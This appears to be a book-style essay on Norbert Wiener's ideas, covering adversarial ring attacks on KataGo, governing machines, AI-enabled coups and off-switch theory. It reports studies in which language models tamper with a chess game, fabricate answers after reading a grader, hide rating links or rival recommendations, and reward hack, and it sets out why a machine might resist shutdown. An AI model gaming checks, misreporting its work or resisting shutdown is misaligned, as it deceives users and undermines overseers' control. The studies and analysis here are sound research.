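Shannon had suggested adding some randomness to a chess machine so that no fixed sequence of moves could beat it every time. Randomness would help little here, because the expert had learned a strategy that he could adapt to whatever the bot did. The attack also sometimes worked on programs that the attacker had never played before, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

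### Does a weak point stay found?

Wiener wrote that anyone who discovers the weak point of a player with a fixed table of values has "found it out for all time". He expected old tricks to eventually stop working against a player that learns. The Go program KataGo does not learn while it plays, but its developers keep training it, so both remarks can be tested on it.

From December 2022, they started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Against a version from May 2023, it won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

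Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to close the gap. Besides testing later versions of KataGo, they put it through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the attacker. They also wondered whether the fault lay in KataGo's type of network, a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. They therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A new ring attack beat every one of these defences:

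| Defence | Defender's search per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat, since most of these figures are well below the original 97 per cent and the attackers needed more training to reach them. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But the resistance covered only the attacks already found. Another attacker discovered a different kind of attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it won less often against deeper search.

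Wiener's remark holds for any single version of KataGo, which will keep losing to a trick until somebody retrains it. His expectation about learning players is only half right here, because the particular trick stopped working but the weakness behind it survived in a slightly different form. The variations are minor to a human player, and people can easily teach a novice to defend against them. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common.

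Self-play is the most likely cause that Tseng and colleagues could identify. It gives a program an opponent of exactly its own strength, but with the same blind spots. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither will attack it, and the mistake goes unpunished for millions of games. Wiener had recommended training a chess machine against "a wide variety of good chess players". That might not have been enough, because many good players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring. The player that did exploit it was weak at Go in general but had been trained specifically to beat KataGo.

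Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a larger and more varied set of opponents, or letting the defending program update itself while attackers probe it. The second proposal would make KataGo a learning machine in Wiener's sense, but such a machine can also learn bad habits from its opponents.

Another response is to return to perfect play where it is feasible. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as a reason to want proofs. Its solvers try to determine whether a group of stones can survive whatever the opponent does. They save work by ignoring parts of the board that cannot affect the answer. A correct proof has no weak point for an opponent to find, which is the advantage of the theory of perfect play that Wiener thought unrealistic. But the solvers handle only local problems, not whole games.

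### A champion's cautious win

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one. He began each game with a handicap of two extra stones, worth a lead of about 17 points. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leave this out. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

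After losing the first game badly, Shin changed his approach and opened the second with a long standard sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won by four and a half points, though he said he had thought at one stage that he was losing. The third game was mostly a quiet contest for territory, and he won it by eleven and a half points, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong paper 信報財經新聞.

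Shin's method was nearly the opposite of Nelson's. The Guangzhou report explains that when KataGo starts a fight, a human opponent has to assume it has already worked out the result, so a player with a lead should avoid fighting. Wiener disliked this kind of caution in minimax, but it suited this opponent. A player can study an opponent and conclude that it should be treated as almost perfect. But the expert who captured rings assumed the same program would play badly in one respect, and he could give it nine stones, whereas Shin needed to receive two.

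In August 2026, after the match, the KataGo project began moving its self-play to transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than its earlier ones. The change of architecture alone is no reason to expect immunity to ring attacks, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to them.

### What a win is evidence of

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so winning at Go can't measure a single quantity called intelligence. A win is evidence about two particular players under particular conditions. Only wins against many different opponents support a more general conclusion, and KataGo had many such wins before anyone found the ring.

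KataGo's blunders also don't prove that it understands nothing about Go, since people have blind spots too. But a person who has lost to the same trick several times usually becomes suspicious and starts to play differently, even before working out how the trick is done. KataGo starts its next game unchanged. It lacks one of Wiener's higher levels of policy, which its developers currently supply by noticing the losses and changing its training. This fits Wiener's view that people keep an advantage at the higher levels, but it gives no reason to think the advantage is permanent, since Tseng and colleagues already propose to automate part of the developers' work.

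Language models can discuss Go much as a person does, which KataGo cannot, but they may still play it badly. *TsuGO* (2026) tested several families of models on problems about whether a group of stones can be saved. The models had the vocabulary, but their most common failures were in organising the search. They never considered the right line of play, accepted a weak line as decisive, or lost track of where the stones were.

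*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) examined a single term, "atari", meaning that a group has only one liberty left. In one test, the same move put a group in atari in one position but not in another. A language-based Go model judged both positions correctly only 14.6 per cent of the time, and most often answered "atari" for both. It also did worse with larger groups. Judging these models by their conversation would lead people to overrate their Go, just as KataGo's victories would lead people to overrate how well it handles rings.

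The attack on KataGo matters to people who plan to use one AI system to watch another, because it suggests that a monitor can be more capable than the system it watches and still be unsafe. The program that beat KataGo was far weaker at Go, and it won because it had trained against a copy of KataGo. A monitor that stays the same while others can probe it repeatedly is open to the same kind of attack, even if it has passed every ordinary test of its ability.

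## Machines told to win: the governing machine, the war game and the monkey's paw

The rules of Go define what counts as winning, but in government and war somebody has to choose a definition before a machine can pursue it. Wiener returned to this problem in several books, drawing partly on a reviewer who had imagined a machine that could run a country.

### A machine to run the state

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Dubarle (1907–1987) was a philosopher trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) counts the review among the general public's first reactions to the book, which had come out about ten weeks earlier. Hardly any machines that we would now call computers existed, and France had none. Dubarle nevertheless thought that the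 new machines probably mattered more than the atomic bomb.

He listed machines that might read print to the blind, search the world's libraries, predict an aircraft's path, run a postal cheque office or play chess. All of them gathered information and turned it into knowledge or decisions, and he asked whether a machine could do the same for a whole country. It would collect figures on production and markets, then predict what was likely to happen, given average human psychology and the steps a government could take. Wiener, who translated much of the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, rendered those steps as "quantities which it is possible to measure". The French original, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), more naturally refers to policies, and Triclot reads it that way. The difference matters because a machine that compares policies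 can govern as well as forecast.

Dubarle thought the anti-aircraft predictor proved that machines could work with probabilities, and the chess machine proved they could find a favourable decision. Human affairs seemed to him like von Neumann's games, but with many players and incomplete rules. His *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would make the state "the best-informed player at each particular level" and the sole coordinator of everyone's decisions. (The French phrase, *le meneur le plus avisé*, is closer to "the shrewdest leader of the game", which implies judgement as well as information.) The state would not need violence, because it would play better than everyone else. The other players would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperating with the plan.

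A much weaker player beat KataGo by studying how it played, which is a reason to doubt this last step. Dubarle instead doubted whether the machine's predictions could ever be stable.

### Ignorance or goodwill

The rules of human games change as people play them and react to the results. Dubarle's example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to foresee Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. A forecast can even make itself wrong. Suppose a machine predicts next year's wheat price, and farmers plant more when the prediction is high, which pushes the price down:

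actual price = 250 − 1.5 × predicted price

A prediction of 100 comes true, but a prediction of 110 leads to a price of 85. If the machine then predicts 85, farmers plant too little and the price rises to 122.5. If it predicts 122.5 the year after, the price falls to about 66. The error grows by half each year, as it does in a room whose thermostat corrects too strongly. A machine that knew the formula could announce 100 and be right, but Dubarle argued that in human affairs the formula keeps changing.

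Dubarle thought such a system could be stable under only two conditions. One was that most players were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, who might deliberately dull their awareness. In the example, farmers who never learn of the prediction can't react to it. The other was that people had enough goodwill to hand their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges, as the farmers would if they let the machine tell them what to plant. He feared that this would lead to a world state founded on deliberate injustice, "a world worse than hell for every clear mind". He advised the cyberneticists to recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

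Dubarle gave no proof that these were the only two conditions, and the wheat market suggests a third. Suppose farmers react less strongly, so that the price is 150 − 0.5 × the prediction. A prediction of 110 leads to a price of 95. If each price becomes the next prediction, the following prices are 102.5 and 98.75, and they settle towards 100 even though everyone has read the forecast and still decides for themselves. Dubarle also became less worried. Triclot records that by September 1950 he was telling readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it.

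### People behind the machine

Wiener accepted the warning but disagreed about the source of the danger. He thought the governing machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that a person or a group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also govern without machines, using methods as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had designed them. He thought something like this had already begun, because both sides in the Cold War were applying game theory through groups of officials who worked like machines. Wiener considered an organisation that used people as cogs, such as an army or a company, to be a kind of machine.

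Wiener was reassured that machines could not cope with the range of things people might do. He thought a machine could dominate only a society whose members no longer differed from one another, and that no society had reached that state. This is less reassuring now that machines can adapt to individuals. His worry about the machines' owners doesn't depend on whether machines can adapt, and he had already expressed it in 1947. In a passage of *Cybernetics* that Heims quotes in his introduction to the later book, Wiener wrote that his own field contributed to "the concentration of power", and he saw only a very slight hope that its benefits would outweigh this.

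In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener added that people who face a dangerous decision may want to place the responsibility on a device that they can't fully understand but that seems objective. He compared this to giving a firing squad some blank cartridges, so that each member can believe he didn't fire a fatal shot. Lucien Kalfon, a former student of the French school for senior civil servants, made a related complaint in *Le Monde* in 1980, arguing that governing machines make their owners more effective without making them wiser. France then had 120,000 automated files on its people, and the average person appeared in 200 of them. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted Kalfon's article beside Dubarle's.

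A recent argument about the concentration of power is closer to Wiener's view than to Dubarle's. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, points out that anyone who seizes a state has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work might remove this check, above all if the systems were loyal to one leader. Dubarle's state still depended on the public being ignorant or willing, but a ruler with enough obedient machines would depend less on either.

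Dubarle's second condition, goodwill, also has a present-day counterpart. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same. The decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. This can happen without anyone seizing power or the systems resisting anyone.

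### Victory on points

Shannon had suggested that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that assessed military situations, and Wiener took the suggestion seriously. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he expected that learning machines might help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Samuel's program had learned by playing checkers, but a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the wars needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Weapons would also change too quickly for old experience to be useful. The machine would therefore have to train on war games, as officers already did.

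A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. Wiener warned that if the rule differs from what a country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, even its survival. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that the machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory explicitly included survival.

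Including survival is harder than it sounds. Suppose a war game gives a plan one point for each enemy base destroyed and subtracts a penalty for each of the country's own cities lost. A restrained plan destroys 40 bases and loses 2 cities, while an all-out attack destroys 90 bases and loses 45.

| Scoring | Restrained plan | All-out attack | The machine chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for lost cities | 40 | 90 | All-out attack |
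| 1 point for each lost city | 38 | 45 | All-out attack |
| 2 points for each lost city | 36 | 0 | Restrained plan |
| 2 points, but the game expects the attack to lose only 15 cities | 36 | 60 | All-out attack |

The designers who chose a one-point penalty accounted for the cities but set the penalty too low. The machine chooses restraint only when the penalty exceeds 50/43, or about 1.16 points, and no military manual lists how many enemy bases a city is worth. In the last row, the penalty is high enough, but the game models the effects of the attack incorrectly.

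Wiener thought this last error especially likely. War games had always lagged behind real wars, and since nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, there were no experts on it. Those who guessed that the damage would be light could present themselves as patriots. If such a war was plainly self-destructive, the armed forces would lose much of their purpose, and missile companies would lose a market that was ideal because each missile could be used only once. Wiener didn't name anyone who had distorted an estimate for these reasons. But his argument shows that a bad objective isn't always an oversight, since some of the people who write it may benefit from leaving things out.

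People use the word "victory" loosely too. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener observed that prejudices and emotional compromises let people call destruction victory, and that nobody can expect a machine to do the same. A general who defined victory carelessly can still recoil when he sees what it involves, but a machine has only the definition to work from.

### Preference and constraint

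One way to protect the cities is to forbid some plans altogether. *The Human Use of Human Beings* distinguishes preferences, which make some of a learning machine's behaviour more likely but leave other behaviour possible, from constraints, which fix a feature of the behaviour so that learning can't alter it. Wiener feared that a learning chess machine might turn to a different task, which could happen if its designers left the rules of chess as preferences. If they build in the rules as constraints, the machine can still learn tactics and policies.

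Suppose a chess machine gains 100 points for a win and loses 5 for an illegal move. The penalty favors legal play, but an illegal move that guarantees a win still nets 95 points. Once the machine learns such a move, it will use it, and its record will look like that of a steadily improving chess player even though it is no longer playing chess. If the program instead offers only legal moves, the machine cannot break the rules, however many points a win is worth.

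In the war game, the designers could exclude every plan that loses more than 20 cities. This rules out the all-out attack whatever the penalty, so they no longer have to decide how many bases a city is worth. But it doesn't help in the last row of the table, where the attack's predicted loss is 15 cities, which is within the limit. A limit on consequences works only as well as the machine predicts them. Chess avoids this problem because its rules restrict the moves themselves. Those rules are few enough to write down completely, but nobody has a complete list of the things a country doesn't want its army to do.

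### The paw and the djinnee

To explain what might go wrong, Wiener turned to stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a retired soldier shows a couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards a man comes to the door from the factory where the couple's son works. The son has died in the machinery, and the company, while admitting no responsibility, offers them £200 in consolation. They wish him back, hear knocking in the night, and use the last wish to send away whatever is outside. (In *The Human Use of Human Beings* the sum is £100, which Wiener later corrected.)

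In the Arabian Nights story, a fisherman opens a sealed bottle and releases a genie. The genie had at first intended to reward whoever freed it, but after centuries in the bottle it resolved to kill its rescuer. The fisherman survives by flattering it into showing how it could fit inside the bottle.

Wiener used the stories in 1954 to name two types of machine. A decision machine that can't learn is the monkey's paw type, because it is "completely literal-minded". It does exactly what its instructions imply, so people should let it decide their conduct only after they have examined the laws of its action and found them acceptable. A machine that learns is the djinnee type. It decides based on what it has learned, and nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made or would accept.

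The types call for different precautions. Someone who reads the paw's instructions carefully enough could in principle find the trap before making a wish. An inspection of the djinnee may reveal little about how it will behave a few days later, because by then it may have learned something new. But Wiener didn't treat the types as separate. By 1961 he was writing that learning machines "are also literal-minded", and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he expected the same of automation that learns.

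A learning machine can fit both descriptions. It may be literal about its criterion of success, as Samuel's program was about winning at checkers, and still surprise its makers in how it meets that criterion. The 1954 distinction is still useful because learning can go wrong even when the criterion is right. A machine that trains only on war games in which the enemy surrenders after one strike may learn to pursue the strike itself. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Correcting a badly written objective would stop systems from exploiting it but would not prevent misgeneralization, and Uuk and colleagues assess the evidence for the two problems separately.

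### The purpose put into the machine

In the best-known sentence of his 1960 article, Wiener urges people to check very carefully whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He is writing about the case where people can't effectively interfere with a machine once they have started it, because it acts so fast and so irrevocably that they lack the information to step in before it has finished. Without that condition, the warning sounds like a demand that designers always state human wishes perfectly.

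The condition makes the demand much more reasonable. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a machine's purpose is wrong in a way that matters. If its operators would notice and stop it nine times in ten, the chance of serious harm is 0.5 per cent. If they can't interfere, the chance is 5 per cent. To get it back to 0.5 per cent, they would have to make a wrong purpose ten times less likely before starting the machine. It also follows that people who are not sure of the purpose shouldn't start a machine they can't stop.

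Wiener makes a more general claim in the sentence just before it. He expected unsatisfactory results when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it. Incomplete communication is normal between people too. A householder who hires a decorator seldom specifies everything, but can check the first wall before the decorator starts the second.

Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* why wishes usually turn out well enough. People compare what they have achieved so far with what they expected, and turn back if necessary, so that "the feedback goes through us". The monkey's paw is terrible because the father sees nothing between the wish and the knock at the door. A war machine that only recommended plans would be much safer than one that carried them out, provided the officers had time to read the plans and were willing to reject them.

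Feedback of this kind doesn't remove the need to know what one wants. An officer can reject a plan only if he recognises what is wrong with it, and the war game's score won't show him. Wiener sometimes wrote as if operators could not intervene. Later in *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to, and that its designers must foresee every step of the process instead of looking a little way ahead and adjusting as they go. This demand for complete foresight is too strong for any machine whose operators can still intervene, and his own account of feedback shows why.

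### Winning by other means

Researchers now call one version of this problem specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) applies the term to an action that scores highly on an evaluation but that the model's developers or users did not intend. The victory on points that Wiener described fits this definition.

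In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested for it with chess. Its researchers gave language models access to a computer running a game against a strong chess engine and told them to win. Some models interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, tried this without any hint in more than a third of its games, though it seldom succeeded. DeepSeek's R1 also tried it unprompted, but less often. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

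The rules of chess limited the engine but not the models, which also had access to the computer. The models therefore resemble the machine in Wiener's warning, for which the rules are only a preference. But Wiener expected a machine to drift into a different task as it learned, whereas these models did not learn during the experiment and already had this tendency when the game began.

The models had almost no chance of winning fairly. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 models, OpenAI's o3 with low reasoning effort achieved a chess rating of only 758. By the standard formula, a player rated 2,000 points below an opponent can expect to score

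1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)) ≈ 0.00001

points a game, or one win in 100,000 games, and the gap to the best engines is wider than that. A model that had received the order to win could therefore cheat or fail. The experiment shows what some models do when no honest route to the goal exists, which is a good reason not to read the figures as the rate of cheating in ordinary work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe it as a single toy setting.

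### Eight settings in 2026

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a wider test. In one of their eight settings, a model must complete a series of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty. The model has information that the grading program checks little more than whether every answer is present and in the right format. It games the specification if it submits an invented answer and doesn't mention the empty file. In another setting, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging a sale that doesn't count. In a third, it gets a programming problem where one test requires a wrong result, so only incorrect code can pass every test. By default, the model may decline to submit anything.

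The least obvious settings compare two situations. In one, the model deals with a friendly customer and an angry one, and should send both a link for rating its service. Leaving out the link more often for the angry customer counts as gaming. Similarly, an email assistant might hide a message recommending a better email assistant more often than it hides one recommending a better assistant for another program.

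Every leading model in the test gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Developers have since released stronger models, so this ranking is out of date. The researchers also looked for a cause. They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model had been made from the first through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent in the first model would thus become between 13 and 27 per cent in the second. On the programming tasks the average increase was 301 per cent, which would turn 10 per cent into about 40.

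Part of this increase may come from the models' greater ability. The researchers note that before the extra training, models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as the one with the empty file, and a model that can't do the task also can't cheat at it. Ability is a less likely explanation in the multiple-choice settings, where gaming takes no skill. However much ability contributed, the result supports Wiener's fear that better learners would be more dangerous if their objective was wrong.

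*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes even closer to the war game. It describes small text-based worlds in which the agent sees one score while the experimenters keep a second, hidden score for what they want, such as safety. In several of these worlds, leading models did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. In a test of whether models would allow an interruption, those that scored well had misunderstood the situation, so their apparent success was an accident.

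Further training didn't correct the failures. The models, which had 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they found the safe one. Prompting them to explore more did not solve this. Samuel's checkers program had a milder form of the same problem, which he countered with occasional drastic changes to its weights.

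The evidence is suggestive but limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties that might lead to a loss of control and rated the evidence for reward hacking, their name for this behaviour, as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. The studies covered models up to the middle of 2025. Some of these models went from simple gaming to tampering directly with their own reward, but only rarely and in artificial conditions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have since added more varied settings, though the researchers invented these too.

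### When the machine knows what you meant

Wiener's stories mislead in one important way. The paw grants the father's wish for money without taking into account anything else he wants, whereas a present-day language model asked for £200 will assume, without being told, that the user wants the son alive. Uuk and colleagues, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguish systems that merely follow orders, systems that apply common sense to them, and systems that work out what people probably intend. The paw belongs to the first kind. Developers now try to build the other two, and for everyday requests they largely succeed.

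Yet the models in the 2026 experiments often seem to have known what people wanted. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the grading program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary. A literal-minded machine might have produced the same text because it did not know that a summary should summarise something. This model had recorded that the article was missing, so a better explanation of what "summary" means would not have changed the result.

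Wiener wrote of a single purpose that somebody puts into the machine. A language model gets its instructions from a user, but its tendencies come from earlier training, in which other people chose what to reward. If that training often rewarded passing tests by any means, a user can ask clearly for honest code and still not get it.

The experiments support this. Telling the models not to exploit particular features of their environment made them do it much less, but did not stop them completely. The paw fails in the opposite way, because in Wiener's reading the father's mistake was to leave out a condition. If he had added that his son must survive, the paw would have had to respect it. A model may break a condition it was given, even when it understands others that nobody stated. In this respect it is more like the djinnee, though nothing in these studies suggests malice.

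According to Uuk and colleagues, a machine that may depart from the literal words of its orders is less likely to carry out a harmful or badly phrased request, but its developers are less able to predict what it will do. An assistant that quietly ignores foolish orders is useful only as long as it judges correctly which orders are foolish. The father in the story would have been much better off with a machine that first asked him how he wanted to get the money.

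## Stopping a machine that acts faster than its operators

In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener worried more about machines that act without waiting than about machines that ask first and give people time to answer. He urged people to check the purpose they put into a machine because they might be unable to interfere in time, and much of the article explains how that could happen even if the machine has a working off switch.

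### Muscles without sensation

Wiener's explanation starts from the remark that "human action is a feedback action". To prevent a disaster, operators need a way to change what the machine does, and they need to know that they should use it. Wiener compared operators who lack this knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia. These patients may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but they don't get the signals from their muscles and tendons that would let them sense their position. They cannot feel that they are about to fall, so they cannot stand up. He thought ataxia could be as great a deprivation as paralysis.

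His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes far more bottles than anyone will buy, and the owner may go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 6,000 unsalable bottles a day at 10 pence each. That wastes £600 a day, or about £108,000 in six months. If the owner had checked the warehouse every week, he would have lost about £4,200 before he stopped the machines. The off switch worked in both cases, and a person can easily count the stock once a week, so this owner's problem is poor reporting rather than a machine that acts too fast for him.

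In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy uses a half-remembered spell to make a broom fetch water for him. He sees the water rising in time to act, but he has forgotten the words that stop the broom, and only his master's return saves him. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the words in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found them.

A driver with good eyes and good brakes can still hit a wall if there is too little time to react. At 20 metres a second, about 45 miles an hour, someone who takes a second and a half to react travels 30 metres before touching the brake. If the wall comes into view 25 metres ahead, better brakes will not help. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener imagined a car that steered itself with photoelectric sensors. He would have hated to ride on its first trial without "a handle by which I could take over control". The handle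 would save him from a tree only if he saw the tree early enough to react.

Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should generally develop in step with the machines' performance. Safety doesn't always require that much. The factory owner has to notice that bottles are piling up, but he can do that without knowing how the machinery works. Recognising trouble is often much easier than understanding its cause. Trouble is hardest to recognise when the harm looks like success, as it did in the factory, where output figures were excellent.

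### How old can a report be?

Late information can also turn sensible corrections into harmful ones. Suppose the factory owner has learned his lesson and now tries to keep 2,000 crates in stock. He has had 2,400 for some time. Each week he adjusts production to remove half of the error in his latest report:

stock next week = stock this week + ½ × (2,000 − stock in the latest report)

With an up-to-date report, the stock goes from 2,400 crates to 2,200, then 2,100, and settles. With a report three weeks old, the stock falls by 200 in each of the first two weeks and reaches the target. But the report still shows 2,400, so the owner cuts another 200, then 200 more, and then 100, bringing the stock to 1,500. By the time his reports show the shortage, it is large, and he overshoots in the other direction when he corrects it.

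| Age of the report | First low | Next high | Next low | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | none | none | none | Approaches 2,000 from above |
| 1 week | 1,900 | 2,025 | 1,994 | Settles quickly |
| 2 weeks | 1,700 | 2,225 | 1,838 | Settles slowly |
| 3 weeks | 1,500 | 2,600 | 1,288 | Swings ever wider |

In the formula the swings in the last row grow without limit, although a real warehouse would eventually run empty. The owner is no more forceful in the last row than in the first. If a report is *d* steps old, the largest share of the error that he can correct at each step without causing endless swings is just under

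2 × sin(90° / (2*d* + 1))

This gives a limit of 2 for an up-to-date report, the same as for the heated room. The limit falls to 1 for a report one step old, 0.62 for two steps and 0.45 for three. The owner with three-week-old reports could therefore steady his stock by correcting 40 per cent of the error instead of half. But a gentler correction leaves the stock further from its target if something keeps pushing it away, as in the room with the open window.

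The machine's speed matters because the formula measures delay in machine steps, not hours. Someone who takes three hours to read a report and respond is three steps behind a machine that acts every hour, but 180 steps behind one that acts every minute. With a delay of 180 steps, the formula limits each correction to less than 1 per cent of the error.

Switching a machine off avoids the swings because the machine can no longer overshoot. But it does not undo what the machine did before its operators learned of the problem, and it is a poor solution when people need the machine to keep running.

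Wiener thought that such problems arise whenever two controllers work together at very different speeds, whichever is faster. His example of a slow partner was science, for which 50 years are like a day in a person's life. A scientist who wants to know whether science is serving human ends can see only a small part of the answer in one lifetime. Wiener therefore thought it naive to assume that the faster people use their new powers, the better.

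One remedy is to have people correct the machine earlier in its work. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener discussed translation machines. Such a machine could offer an expert several versions of each sentence to choose from, instead of a finished text to judge. If it misunderstands a term in the fifth sentence of a 300-sentence report, the expert can correct it before the mistake spreads. He wanted the same for medicine, where the machine would pick out facts and the doctor would make the diagnosis. But the machine can then work only as fast as the expert. Most people now accept machine translations of everyday text without checking each sentence, which is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm.

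### Dangers without a label

When nobody can step in, engineers can also rely on a device designed to break harmlessly. A pump that fails by emptying itself is often much better than one that explodes under pressure. By 1964 such "failsafe" devices were a fashionable protection against accidental nuclear war. Wiener called the technique legitimate and useful against dangers people already understand, but of very little value against those they have not recognised.

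The pump's designer, for example, had to know that high pressure was dangerous and that an empty pump was safe. But if a pump supplies a fire hose or cools a reactor, emptying it may be the worst outcome. A failsafe device therefore depends on its designer's judgement about which state is harmless, and that judgement can be wrong or go out of date.

Unlike the pump, an off switch can stop a machine that goes wrong in a way its designer did not foresee. But somebody still has to recognise the fault, and "off" has to be a safe state, as it is for the bottle factory but not for a machine halfway through landing an aircraft. Wiener accepted that failsafe devices might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe, but denied that they were sufficient.

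### The clever slave

People who want to be able to stop a machine usually also want it to be very capable. Wiener thought these wishes conflict, as they do for a slave owner who wants a slave to be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He wrote that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that this conflict also makes it self-contradictory.

He gave little argument for this beyond his example of the clever Greek slave, but one is easy to supply. Suppose a master and his servant disagree about the safer road on 10 journeys out of 100, and the servant is right on 8 of those 10. If the servant always obeys, they take the worse road 8 times. If they always follow the servant's judgement, they take it twice. The servant's better judgement helps only when he overrules his master or changes his master's mind. He faces this choice even if he has no interests of his own. He doesn't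 need to disobey, because a master who always takes good advice ends up doing what his servant thinks best.

The argument depends heavily on the word "complete," as did the claim about Samuel's program. A servant can be very clever and still obey almost every time, and a master may sensibly accept a few worse journeys to keep the final decision.

A machine that obeys perfectly can still be dangerous. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener described a type of manager, the "gadget worshiper", who is impatient with human subordinates and delighted to replace them with machines that never talk back. If the manager's purposes are morally doubtful, the machine will not reprove him, "even to the extent of a questioning glance". An off switch protects the public from such a machine only if the person holding it wants to use it.

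### The off-switch game

Half a century later, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled the conflict between usefulness and obedience mathematically. They started from Alan Turing's suggestion, in a 1951 radio talk, that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". As Stuart Russell, one of the researchers, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine may therefore have a reason to prevent people from turning it off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it cannot achieve its goal while it is off.

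Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that is considering a single action. Its goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it is unsure whether she would benefit from the action. It has these options:

- act at once, bypassing her;
- tell her what it plans to do, and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off;
- switch itself off.

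Being off counts as 0. Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If the human knows which case she is in, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone and waiting for the human's decision, because that decision carries information about what she wants. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

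Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting for the decision, and it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

### A robot that is sure, or a human who errs

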